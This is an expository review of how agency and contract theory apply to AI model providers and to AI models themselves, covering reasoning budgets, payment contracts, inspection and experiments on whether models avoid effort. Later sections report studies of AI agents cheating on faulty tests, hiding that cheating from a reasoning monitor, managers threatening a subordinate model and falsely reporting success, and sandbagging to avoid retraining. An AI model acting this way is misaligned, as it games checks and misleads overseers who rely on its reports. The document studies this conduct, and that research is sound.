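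With little reasoning, the user gains about $1.09 and the first provider earns about $0.06. With a lot of reasoning, the user gains $0.55 and the provider earns $0.25. The second provider is much less efficient and can offer the user only about $0.38, so the first provider chooses the longer reasoning and still keeps the customer, although the total gain falls from $1.15 to $0.80. The provider does more work than is best for the two parties combined, so it isn't shirking.

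In experiments with open models on mathematics, science and general questions, the best possible total gain was up to 19% higher than the gain the market produced. Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers offer a quality and a price. The winner receives the value of its answers minus the gain that the second-best offer would have given the user. Under this payment rule, providers profit most by choosing the efficient amount of reasoning.

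In the example, the auction restores the total gain of $1.15, but the provider's profit rises to $0.65 and the user gets only $0.50, slightly less than before. A user who cares more about their own gain than about efficiency might therefore prefer the wasteful market.

### Paying as if testing a hypothesis

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) began research on contracts for AI-written text with *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*. They asked how to pay a provider so that it uses its best model when the user can score the text but does not know the provider's computing costs.

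Their answer uses statistical tests. A test looks at the score and decides whether the best model wrote the text. It can fail by passing text from a cheaper model or by rejecting text from the best one. Suppose the user knows only that a cheaper model saves the provider at most *b*. Saig and colleagues prove that the cheapest contract that works whatever the exact costs is an optimal test multiplied by a sum of money. The average payment is

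*b* / (1 − FP/TP),

where TP is the probability that text from the best model passes, and FP is the same probability for the cheaper model most likely to pass. In the $10 task, *b* is $0.90, TP is 0.9 and FP is 0.6, which gives $2.70, as in the table. In this setting, the resemblance that Holmström noticed between pay and statistical inference is exact.

The formula also shows how much more the user must pay when the evaluator is unreliable. Suppose the user's checking software misjudges 10% of correct results and 10% of incorrect ones. The large model's results then pass with probability 0.82 and the small model's with probability 0.58. The payment for a pass rises from $3 to $3.75, and average pay rises to about $3.08.

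Saig and colleagues computed such contracts for three sizes of CodeLlama, a family of programming models, using published success rates on two sets of programming problems. On both sets, a user who didn't know what the models cost to run had to pay about 15% more, because the middle model might be as cheap to run as the smallest while performing closer to the best. The easier set required the more expensive contract because the models' success rates on it were closer together.

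They also studied conversation, where another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 10. Among contracts where pay never falls as the score rises, the one with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest scores, a base rate for middling scores and a higher rate for the highest. These results come from benchmark questions, and a provider's real customers ask about a much wider range of things.

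### Choosing a model and a token budget

A provider that uses the right model can still stop it too soon. *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, by Nanda Kishore Sreenivas and Kate Larson, therefore lets the agent choose both a model and a number of tokens, *x*. In their model the agent is a specialist firm that pays for the computation itself. The accuracy of its work, in percent, is

*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)).

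*M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *k* determines how quickly it gets there. Each additional token adds less accuracy than the one before.

The principal pays a share α of the value of the output. With value measured so that one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1, the agent receives α*q*(*x*) and pays *cx* for computation. It adds tokens until the last one earns as much as it costs, so that α*Mk*e^(−*kx*) = *c*. This gives

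*x* = (1/*k*) ln(α/τ), where τ = *c*/(*Mk*).

The number τ is the cost of the first token divided by the value it adds. If the agent's share is no higher than τ, it does not use the model at all. Above τ, it reaches an accuracy of *M*(1 − τ/α) and earns a profit of

*M*(α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)).

Now let the agent choose between a cheap model, L, and a dearer one with a higher ceiling, H. If L has the lower τ, it is the more profitable choice at small shares. As the share grows, H's higher ceiling matters more, and the agent switches at the share θ where the two profits are equal:

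*M*ₕ(θ − τₕ − τₕ ln(θ/τₕ)) = *M*ₗ(θ − τₗ − τₗ ln(θ/τₗ)).

If θ is above 1, the agent never switches, because even the full value of the output would not justify using the more expensive model. If H has the lower τ, the agent always uses H, even though each of H's tokens costs more.

The principal keeps (1 − α)*M*(1 − τ/α), which is largest at α = √τ. With two models, the principal compares the best share that leaves the agent using L with the best share that makes it use H. The second share is √τₕ, or θ if √τₕ is too small to make the agent switch.

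With a single model, the agency cost disappears as computation becomes cheaper, but slowly.

| τ | Best share | Agency cost as a percentage of the first-best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.9% |

When τ is small, cutting the cost of computation to a hundredth only cuts the agency cost to about a tenth. If the agent's share is high enough to pay for the last useful token, the agent also earns that share on the accuracy that the first few tokens achieved cheaply. Half of the agency cost is the agent's profit, and the other half is value lost because the agent stops too early.

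The linear contract contributes to this loss. In the theory, the model and the number of tokens determine accuracy exactly, so a principal who knew the formula could achieve the first-best by paying a fixed sum for reaching the first-best accuracy and nothing for less. A linear share is easier to defend when accuracy depends partly on luck or the principal does not know the formula.

### The calibration

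Sreenivas and Larson estimated these curves for six small open-weight models. They gave each model 2,962 medium-difficulty problems from the MATH dataset and recorded how many tokens each answer took. For each token budget, they counted the problems that the model solved within it. The curves fit closely once they allow for the "burn-in" tokens that a model writes before its accuracy rises above zero.

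The smaller Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, has an accuracy ceiling of 50% and a burn-in of 134 tokens. The larger one, with 3 billion, has a ceiling of 82% and a burn-in of 177. Sreenivas and Larson set the cost of a token at 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger. With these costs, the agent switches to the larger model at a share of 0.367. On the fitted curves, the switch cuts token use from about 700 to about 590 and raises accuracy from 47% to 70%.

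The principal's best contract pays exactly this share. If the principal could choose the model and the agent chose only the budget, the best share would be 0.227, so part of the pay serves only to make the agent switch models. In the first-best, the larger model would write about 800 tokens and reach 78%, so the agent shirks on tokens even when it uses the right model. The agency cost is about 17, of which 14 is the agent's profit.

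Sreenivas and Larson checked the theory by having a learning algorithm play the agent. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose a model and a budget for 16 problems, and observed its profit. The table compares the predicted switching point with the one the algorithm learned.

| Cheaper and dearer model | Cost of a dearer token | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|
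| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 0.0200 | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, DeepSeek 7B | 0.0075 | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma E2B, Gemma E4B | 0.0060 | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B, Gemma E4B | 0.0100 | 0.419 | 0.388 |
| Llama 1B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 0.0075 | 1.331 | Always cheaper model |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, Gemma E4B | 0.0075 | None | Always dearer model |

In the last pair, Gemma's tokens cost 50% more than DeepSeek's, but Gemma needs fewer of them and has a higher ceiling. Agreement was similar for eight pairs tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. A second algorithm, acting as the principal for the Llama pair, learned to offer a share close to the predicted one.

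The experiment confirms that the fitted curves predict the most profitable choice. It cannot show that real providers make that choice, because the algorithm's reward already subtracted the cost of the tokens. The switching points also depend on prices that Sreenivas and Larson mostly chose so that a switch would occur.

### What inspection adds

Payment by results requires someone to check the results, and checking can cost more than the work. Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed checking cost does not change the best share, but the principal gives up on the task if that cost exceeds *M*(1 − √τ)², the most the principal could gain if checking were free.

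*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies users who see a free but crude signal before deciding whether to pay for a closer inspection. In a simple case, good work is worth 2 to the user and costs the provider 1, while bad work is worth nothing and costs nothing. The user can tell them apart only through an inspection, which costs 1. To get good work, the user must pay 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, which leaves none of the first-best gain of 1.

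Inspecting at random seems to solve this. The user could inspect one job in ten, paying 10 if the work is good and nothing for jobs it does not inspect. The provider still earns 1 on average, and the user gains 0.9. By inspecting less often and paying more each time, the user can get as close to the first-best as it likes. Like Mirrlees's rare but severe punishments, the scheme relies on extreme payments. Saig and colleagues therefore consider a rule that an inspection may only reduce the provider's pay. The user would then have to pay 10 for every job to make a one-in-ten inspection effective, and could not gain anything, however often it inspected.

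A crude signal helps if it is informative. In the first experiment, the provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o to answer 805 prompts. The free signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters. Inspection revealed whether people preferred the answer to one by GPT-4 Turbo, and a preferred answer was worth $2 to the user. Length was informative partly because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o.

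Under the best contract, only short answers are inspected. The provider earns $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison and $0.03 for any long one. Under these terms, it uses GPT-4o, and the user gains $1.00 per prompt, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection.

The second experiment used success rates from real software repairs, with two initial tests and eight optional ones. When tests are cheap, the user should run the optional tests after the code passes both initial tests. When tests are more expensive, the user should run them only after the code fails both, and when they are more expensive still, the user should not run them at all. The calculation treats tests as independent measures of quality. If a provider could tailor its code to the tests, the user would again be rewarding the wrong thing.

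### Who pays for the computation

The classical results fully apply again when the provider pays for the computation, the user can't see how much it uses, and the price doesn't depend on the result. A subscription comes closest to a flat wage, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen warn in *Teaming Up with AI* that it encourages providers to settle for lower quality. They report that Amazon now advises firms to buy some AI services by outcome, for example at one price for each job candidate screened and another for each successful hire. Reputation can also restrain a provider that wants repeat business, as Zhang and colleagues note, if customers eventually notice poor work.

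Some services let the user set the reasoning budget and pay for the tokens. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) analyzes such services and distinguishes the price from the default budget, which the provider still chooses. Even a user who sets the budget must trust that the advertised model does the reasoning and that the bill is accurate.

The conflict over computation disappears when the user runs the model and pays for the computation, because the user then chooses the model and the budget, bears the whole cost and receives the whole benefit. A model may still reason briefly if its developer penalized long answers in training, but it saves no money by stopping early. If the computation costs the user the same as it costs the provider, the user in the $10 task would spend $1.00 on the large model and keep the full gain of $8.00. Offering the model $3 for a correct result would add nothing,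 unless the model had some stake of its own in what it does.

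## Whether AI models behave as if effort were costly

A user who runs a model and pays for its computation needs an incentive contract only if the model has an interest of its own. Agency theory usually assumes that this interest is a dislike of work. Writers on AI disagree about whether models have anything like it, and few have tested the question.

### Claims about AI and shirking

Cheng and colleagues, whose model of teams includes an AI that always works, call it a common view that AI is not subject to moral hazard. They quote Foucault and co-authors, who wrote in 2025 that AI does not "shirk in effort, become sloppy when bored or fatigued" or pursue perks such as corporate jets. Foucault and co-authors add that such a dutiful agent creates other agency problems, because it pursues the objective people wrote down even when they meant something else. In one of their examples, researchers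 asked an AI to design a rail network without crashes, and it stopped all the trains.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that reward functions could prevent shirking, but they also warn that advanced AI may be harder for people to control or work with because it is opaque. They cite a model that developers had fine-tuned only to write insecure code, which then advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. If training for one behavior can change unrelated ones, rewarding diligence may also change other behaviors. Hadfield and Koh also doubt that textbook models of preference fit current AI. Some experiments find that language models choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, while other work casts doubt on whether the models' preferences are stable.

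Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers whether performance pay would work on AI agents. Such pay appeals to self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. A bonus would then have no effect unless developers first made the agent care about money, and doing so would create the kind of conflict of interest that performance pay is meant to solve. Kolt also argues that when AI agents fail, it is often because they lack competence, not motivation. For example, a customer-service agent may misstate a company's policy because it has never met a similar case.

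Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen write in *Teaming Up with AI* that it is unclear how AI agents respond to incentives, and that the agents' responses depend on training and fine-tuning. The responses could therefore differ between models.

Suppose an agent's utility is *v* times its pay minus *c* times its effort. Foucault and co-authors say that *c* is zero, while Kolt says that *v* may be zero. If *c* is zero, a flat wage is enough. But if *v* is zero and *c* is not, the agent shirks and no bonus can stop it, which is worse for the principal than the textbook case. An experiment showing that AI models ignore offers of money is therefore evidence about *v*, but little evidence about *c*.

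### A test for effort cost

An agent behaves as if effort were costly if it does less work when nothing rewards quality, even though the work costs the user nothing, and more when something it values depends on the result. Both conditions are necessary. An agent that does too little whatever the stakes may be unable to do better. An agent with no effort cost may still do more when the stakes rise, because it infers that the user wants a thorough job.

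Psychologists can test whether people avoid effort without relying on pay by using a demand selection task, in which a person repeatedly chooses between a more and a less mentally demanding activity. *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* describes 12 such studies, in which people chose between an effortful task, such as simple addition, and either doing nothing or watching a computer do the work. The studies found little evidence that people avoid effort when the alternative is doing nothing, and some hints that they prefer effort. This fits the U-shaped effort cost in Holmstrom's lectures.

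The same design would work for a language model. An experimenter could offer it a long task and a short one with the same reward, and vary the order and wording. A model that kept choosing the short task would pass the first part of the test. Because the rewards are equal, the experimenter would not need to find one that influences the model's choices.

Poor or missing work has several other possible causes, and they respond to different remedies.

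| Explanation | What should improve the work |
|---|---|
| Effort cost | A larger reward that the agent values, or a shorter task |
| Inability | A more capable model, more computation or another attempt |
| Trained brevity | A clear request for a fuller answer |
| A flawed reward | A better test or measure |
| Deliberate underperformance | A change in what follows from a good result |

The experimenter also has to fix the model and the amount of computation, since otherwise the provider may be the one economizing.

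Trained brevity is the hardest of these to distinguish from an effort cost. Suppose an answer of *x* tokens has a quality of 100(1 − e^(−*x*/200)), and training rewarded quality minus 0.05 per token. A model that learned this perfectly stops at about 460 tokens, where quality is 90 and one more token would add only 0.05. A user who pays nothing for tokens would want a longer answer. In this example, the model behaves exactly like an agent with an effort cost of 0.05 per token.

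If a user offered a bonus that doubled the value the agent places on quality, an agent with a real effort cost would continue to about 600 tokens and reach a quality of 95. A model that had only learned when to stop would still stop at 460 tokens, because the bonus was not part of its training reward. A better contract would not help with such a model, but the user could try asking for a more thorough answer, or a developer could change the training.

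### Offers of money

The idea that offering a tip improves a model's answers spread on social media in late 2023. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes tests from December 2023 in which prompts to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 ended with either an offer of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response or a remark that the user would not tip. Varying the amount makes sense because an agent that finds effort costly should work harder for a larger sum, if it wants the money.

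Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* that neither tips nor threats had a meaningful effect on models' performance on difficult benchmarks. The researchers compared nine prompts with a baseline on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with nearly 5,000 trials per prompt and model (Aktagon, *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?*, 2026). The tips ranged from $1,000 to $1 trillion (Ukranews, *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats*). Some prompts greatly changed the results on individual questions, but nobody could predict which questions a given prompt would help. This may explain why so many users believed in tipping, since someone who tries it on a few questions will sometimes see a large improvement.

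The result counts against the popular claim, at least for those models. It fits equally well with Foucault and co-authors' view that AI does not shirk and with Kolt's view about pay. A model that gained nothing from money would not respond to an offer of a trillion dollars, however much it disliked work. It might also have no reason to believe the offer. If the questions were too hard, extra effort would not have helped.

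Economists often use "real-effort tasks", which are tedious and take people time and attention. *Artificial Effort* tested 23 language models on eight of them. The best, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 82.5%. Most models solved most of the tasks, but they did badly on Sudoku and on counting zeros. Offering the models money again made no difference.

The uneven scores suggest that the models failed some tasks because they were unable to do them. A model that disliked tedious work should also have made mistakes on addition, where many models were nearly perfect. Language models usually read text in chunks of several characters, which may make counting single digits hard for them however carefully they work. But the scores alone can't rule out a cost of effort, because the tasks that models failed may also require the most steps.

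### Words compared with computation

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compared an offer of reward with an actual increase in resources. The experiment used 60 tasks whose answers a program could check: finding a common slot in several calendars, filtering tables, answering questions from documents and planning dependent tasks. Some prompts were neutral, while others told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success.

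Each version of the prompt ran in two setups, for 240 runs in all. In the first, a small DeepSeek model had a thinking budget of 1,200 tokens and one attempt. The second setup sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3,000 tokens. It also checked every answer and allowed a second attempt after a failure.

| Prompt | Resources | Tasks solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
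| Neutral | Basic | 54 of 60 | 823 |
| Bonus and job threat | Basic | 52 of 60 | 879 |
| Neutral | Extra | 60 of 60 | 1,103 |
| Bonus and job threat | Extra | 60 of 60 | 1,062 |

In the setup with basic resources, successes were slightly less common when the prompt mentioned a bonus, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.62). Token counts, a more direct measure of work, were 7% higher with the bonus prompt in that setup and 4% lower in the other, so they show no consistent rise in effort either.

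Extra resources did help, and almost all of the improvement came from the calendar tasks. With the neutral prompt, the small model solved 9 of the 15 calendar tasks, and the better-equipped system solved them all. This is what we would expect if the small model failed because it couldn't do the tasks reliably. Su provided a better model, more computation and a second attempt all at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. These changes also raised the cost, weighted by assumed token prices, to 4.8 times its former level.

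The experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the bonus, because the small model already solved nearly everything outside the calendar tasks. That left about 15 tasks where more effort could have made a difference.

Su also gives a theoretical reason to expect that mentioning a bonus in the prompt will have no effect. A rational agent chooses the same action in any two situations with the same available actions and payoffs. Mentioning a bonus changes neither the actions nor the payoffs unless a real reward follows, so it can affect the agent's choice only by changing what the agent believes. By this argument, even a model with a large effort cost could ignore the prompt. Su acknowledges that nobody in the experiment could pay the models.

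The larger effects in the same paper come from Su's simulation of an agent working through 3,000 tasks, run 20 times for each of four management schemes. With a fixed prompt and no incentives, the agent made almost no effort and succeeded 54% of the time. With a full scheme of audits, bonuses, promotions and better resource allocation, its average effort was 0.556 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it succeeded 81% of the time.

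Su built an effort cost of ½*e*² into the simulated agent, so the simulation can't show whether real models dislike work. Su also gave the agent a direct liking for effort, worth 0.3*e*, but only under the full scheme. An agent with just these two terms chooses an effort of 0.3, so more than half of the simulated rise in effort comes from an assumption about the agent's motivation rather than from its pay or prospects.

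### Too little work and too much

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. When asked for a whole program, it often wrote only part of the code and left comments in place of the rest. Programmers shared remedies on forums, such as offering the model a tip, threatening it, or telling it that laziness was futile. In December, OpenAI said it had not intended the change. In January 2024, it released a version designed to complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly.

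The complaints match the first part of the test for effort cost, since the model did less than it could without saving the user anything. But the cause could equally have been a habit of brevity learned in training. OpenAI addressed the problem by changing the model rather than by offering it anything. That favors the habit explanation, though a developer could presumably train away an effort cost too. Stories of threats that worked are hard to interpret because the people telling them rarely ran the same request many times without the threat.

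Language models continued to skip work after GPT-4. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) list laziness, including answers that stop too soon, among the common faults of language models. They call it a "behavioral artifact", which is apt because a count of missing parts describes the output without explaining it. A model may leave out part of an answer because it has learned to be brief, lost track of the request or could not do that part. The omissions would show an effort cost only if they also became rarer when the model had more to gain.

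More recent complaints are often that models do too much. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill wrote that "Work costs nothing to an LLM" (a large language model; quoted in Willison 2026). He regards human laziness as a virtue in programming, because people who will have to maintain a program try to keep it simple. In his view, a model keeps adding code that makes the system larger but no better. *Teaming Up with AI* mentions a case in which AI agents talked to one another endlessly, wasting computation.

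An agent that disliked every token it wrote would have stopped. These cases are therefore evidence against a general cost of effort, but they are anecdotes and have other possible explanations. For example, training may have rewarded long answers or visible activity. The amount of output is also a poor measure of effort, because a short, well-designed program can take more thought than a long one, and a model could in principle write a great deal while avoiding thinking.

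Agents may also misjudge how much work a task needs. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe early experiments in which AI agents could predict which parts of a project would need more resources, but could not necessarily divide a budget well between them. An agent that spends too little on the hardest part may therefore have planned badly. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also report a 2026 study by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, in which an agent estimated what each part would gain from more money and an ordinary algorithm divided the budget. This preserved more of the project's quality than letting an agent set the budget, especially when the budget was small.

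### Cheating when stopping was allowed

The most detailed recent evidence concerns cheating on tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code specific to the tests' inputs, and to write ABORT and explain why if they couldn't complete the task.

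Agents could therefore stop and lose almost nothing. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then added a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that did not read it. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

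A flawed reward explains these results better than reluctance to work does, since the tests accepted what the instructions forbade. An agent that wanted to do as little as possible would have written ABORT, but every cheater in the first experiment wrote its own code. In terms of the earlier ten-hour example, the agents kept working but did the wrong thing. Reluctance may still play some part, because code that merely returns the expected answers can take less thought than a real solution.

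The agents acted as if they wanted acceptance, even though it brought them no money or extra computation. Acceptance therefore gives experimenters a reward that changes what models do, unlike a promised tip. A better test of effort cost could make acceptance depend on honest work and vary the amount required. If agents gave up sooner as the work became longer but no harder, that would suggest an effort cost.

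The prospect of acceptance does not fully explain the cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents shown those cheats then cheated too. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which nothing was marked as accepted. In those networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat may work partly as a demonstration, since it shows agents code that passes when every correct solution fails.

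Messages could reduce the cheating without changing anyone's pay or making honest work easier. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. In a team with one cheater and no cheat marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after an honest teammate posted one, and 2 did after two warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, though, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

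The behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This supports Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's view that responses to incentives depend on training, but one setting isn't enough to rank developers. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and others, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Hu and others point out that a model may copy few cheats because it has trouble carrying them out, not because it is honest.

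Agents were also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Of those that had seen one, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if the first agent had not. If a model's willingness to work depends on context as much as cheating did here, an effort cost measured in one conversation may not appear in the next.

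Asking a model for its reasons does not settle whether it behaves as if effort were costly. Agents in Vaid's experiments often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the system had accepted it, but written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behavior. Vaid describes an earlier experiment in which training penalized models when a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the models kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Similarly, a model that says it stopped because the task was finished may have stopped for another reason.

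### False reports and deliberate failure

An employee who has shirked may lie about it, so a false report of success can look like a sign of shirking. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI manages a subordinate model that refuses a task. Grok and Gemini models threatened the subordinate and then falsely reported that the task was complete, while Anthropic's models did neither.

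The managers that lied did not avoid work, since they kept pressing the subordinate when they could have reported the refusal at once. Their behavior suggests that they were inclined to report success, perhaps because training rewarded reports that sounded successful. But a manager that found effort costly might also lie to avoid doing the task itself, so the benchmark does not rule out that motive. By contrast, the models in Su's experiment almost never falsely claimed success on short tasks that a program checked, though they had little opportunity to deceive anyone.

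A model might also fail on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might do badly on a test of dangerous abilities if it expected a high score to lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. The model would be trying to avoid those consequences, not the work, and a convincing mistake can take as much work as a correct answer. From outside, this would still look like shirking, because the model would do worse than it could.

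In agency theory, an AI model that deliberately fails to avoid the consequences of a high score has a private benefit from failure. A bonus for success would help only if it outweighed that benefit. Telling the model that the result matters could backfire, because it has more reason to fail when more depends on a high score. The same message would not make an agent that merely disliked work do worse.
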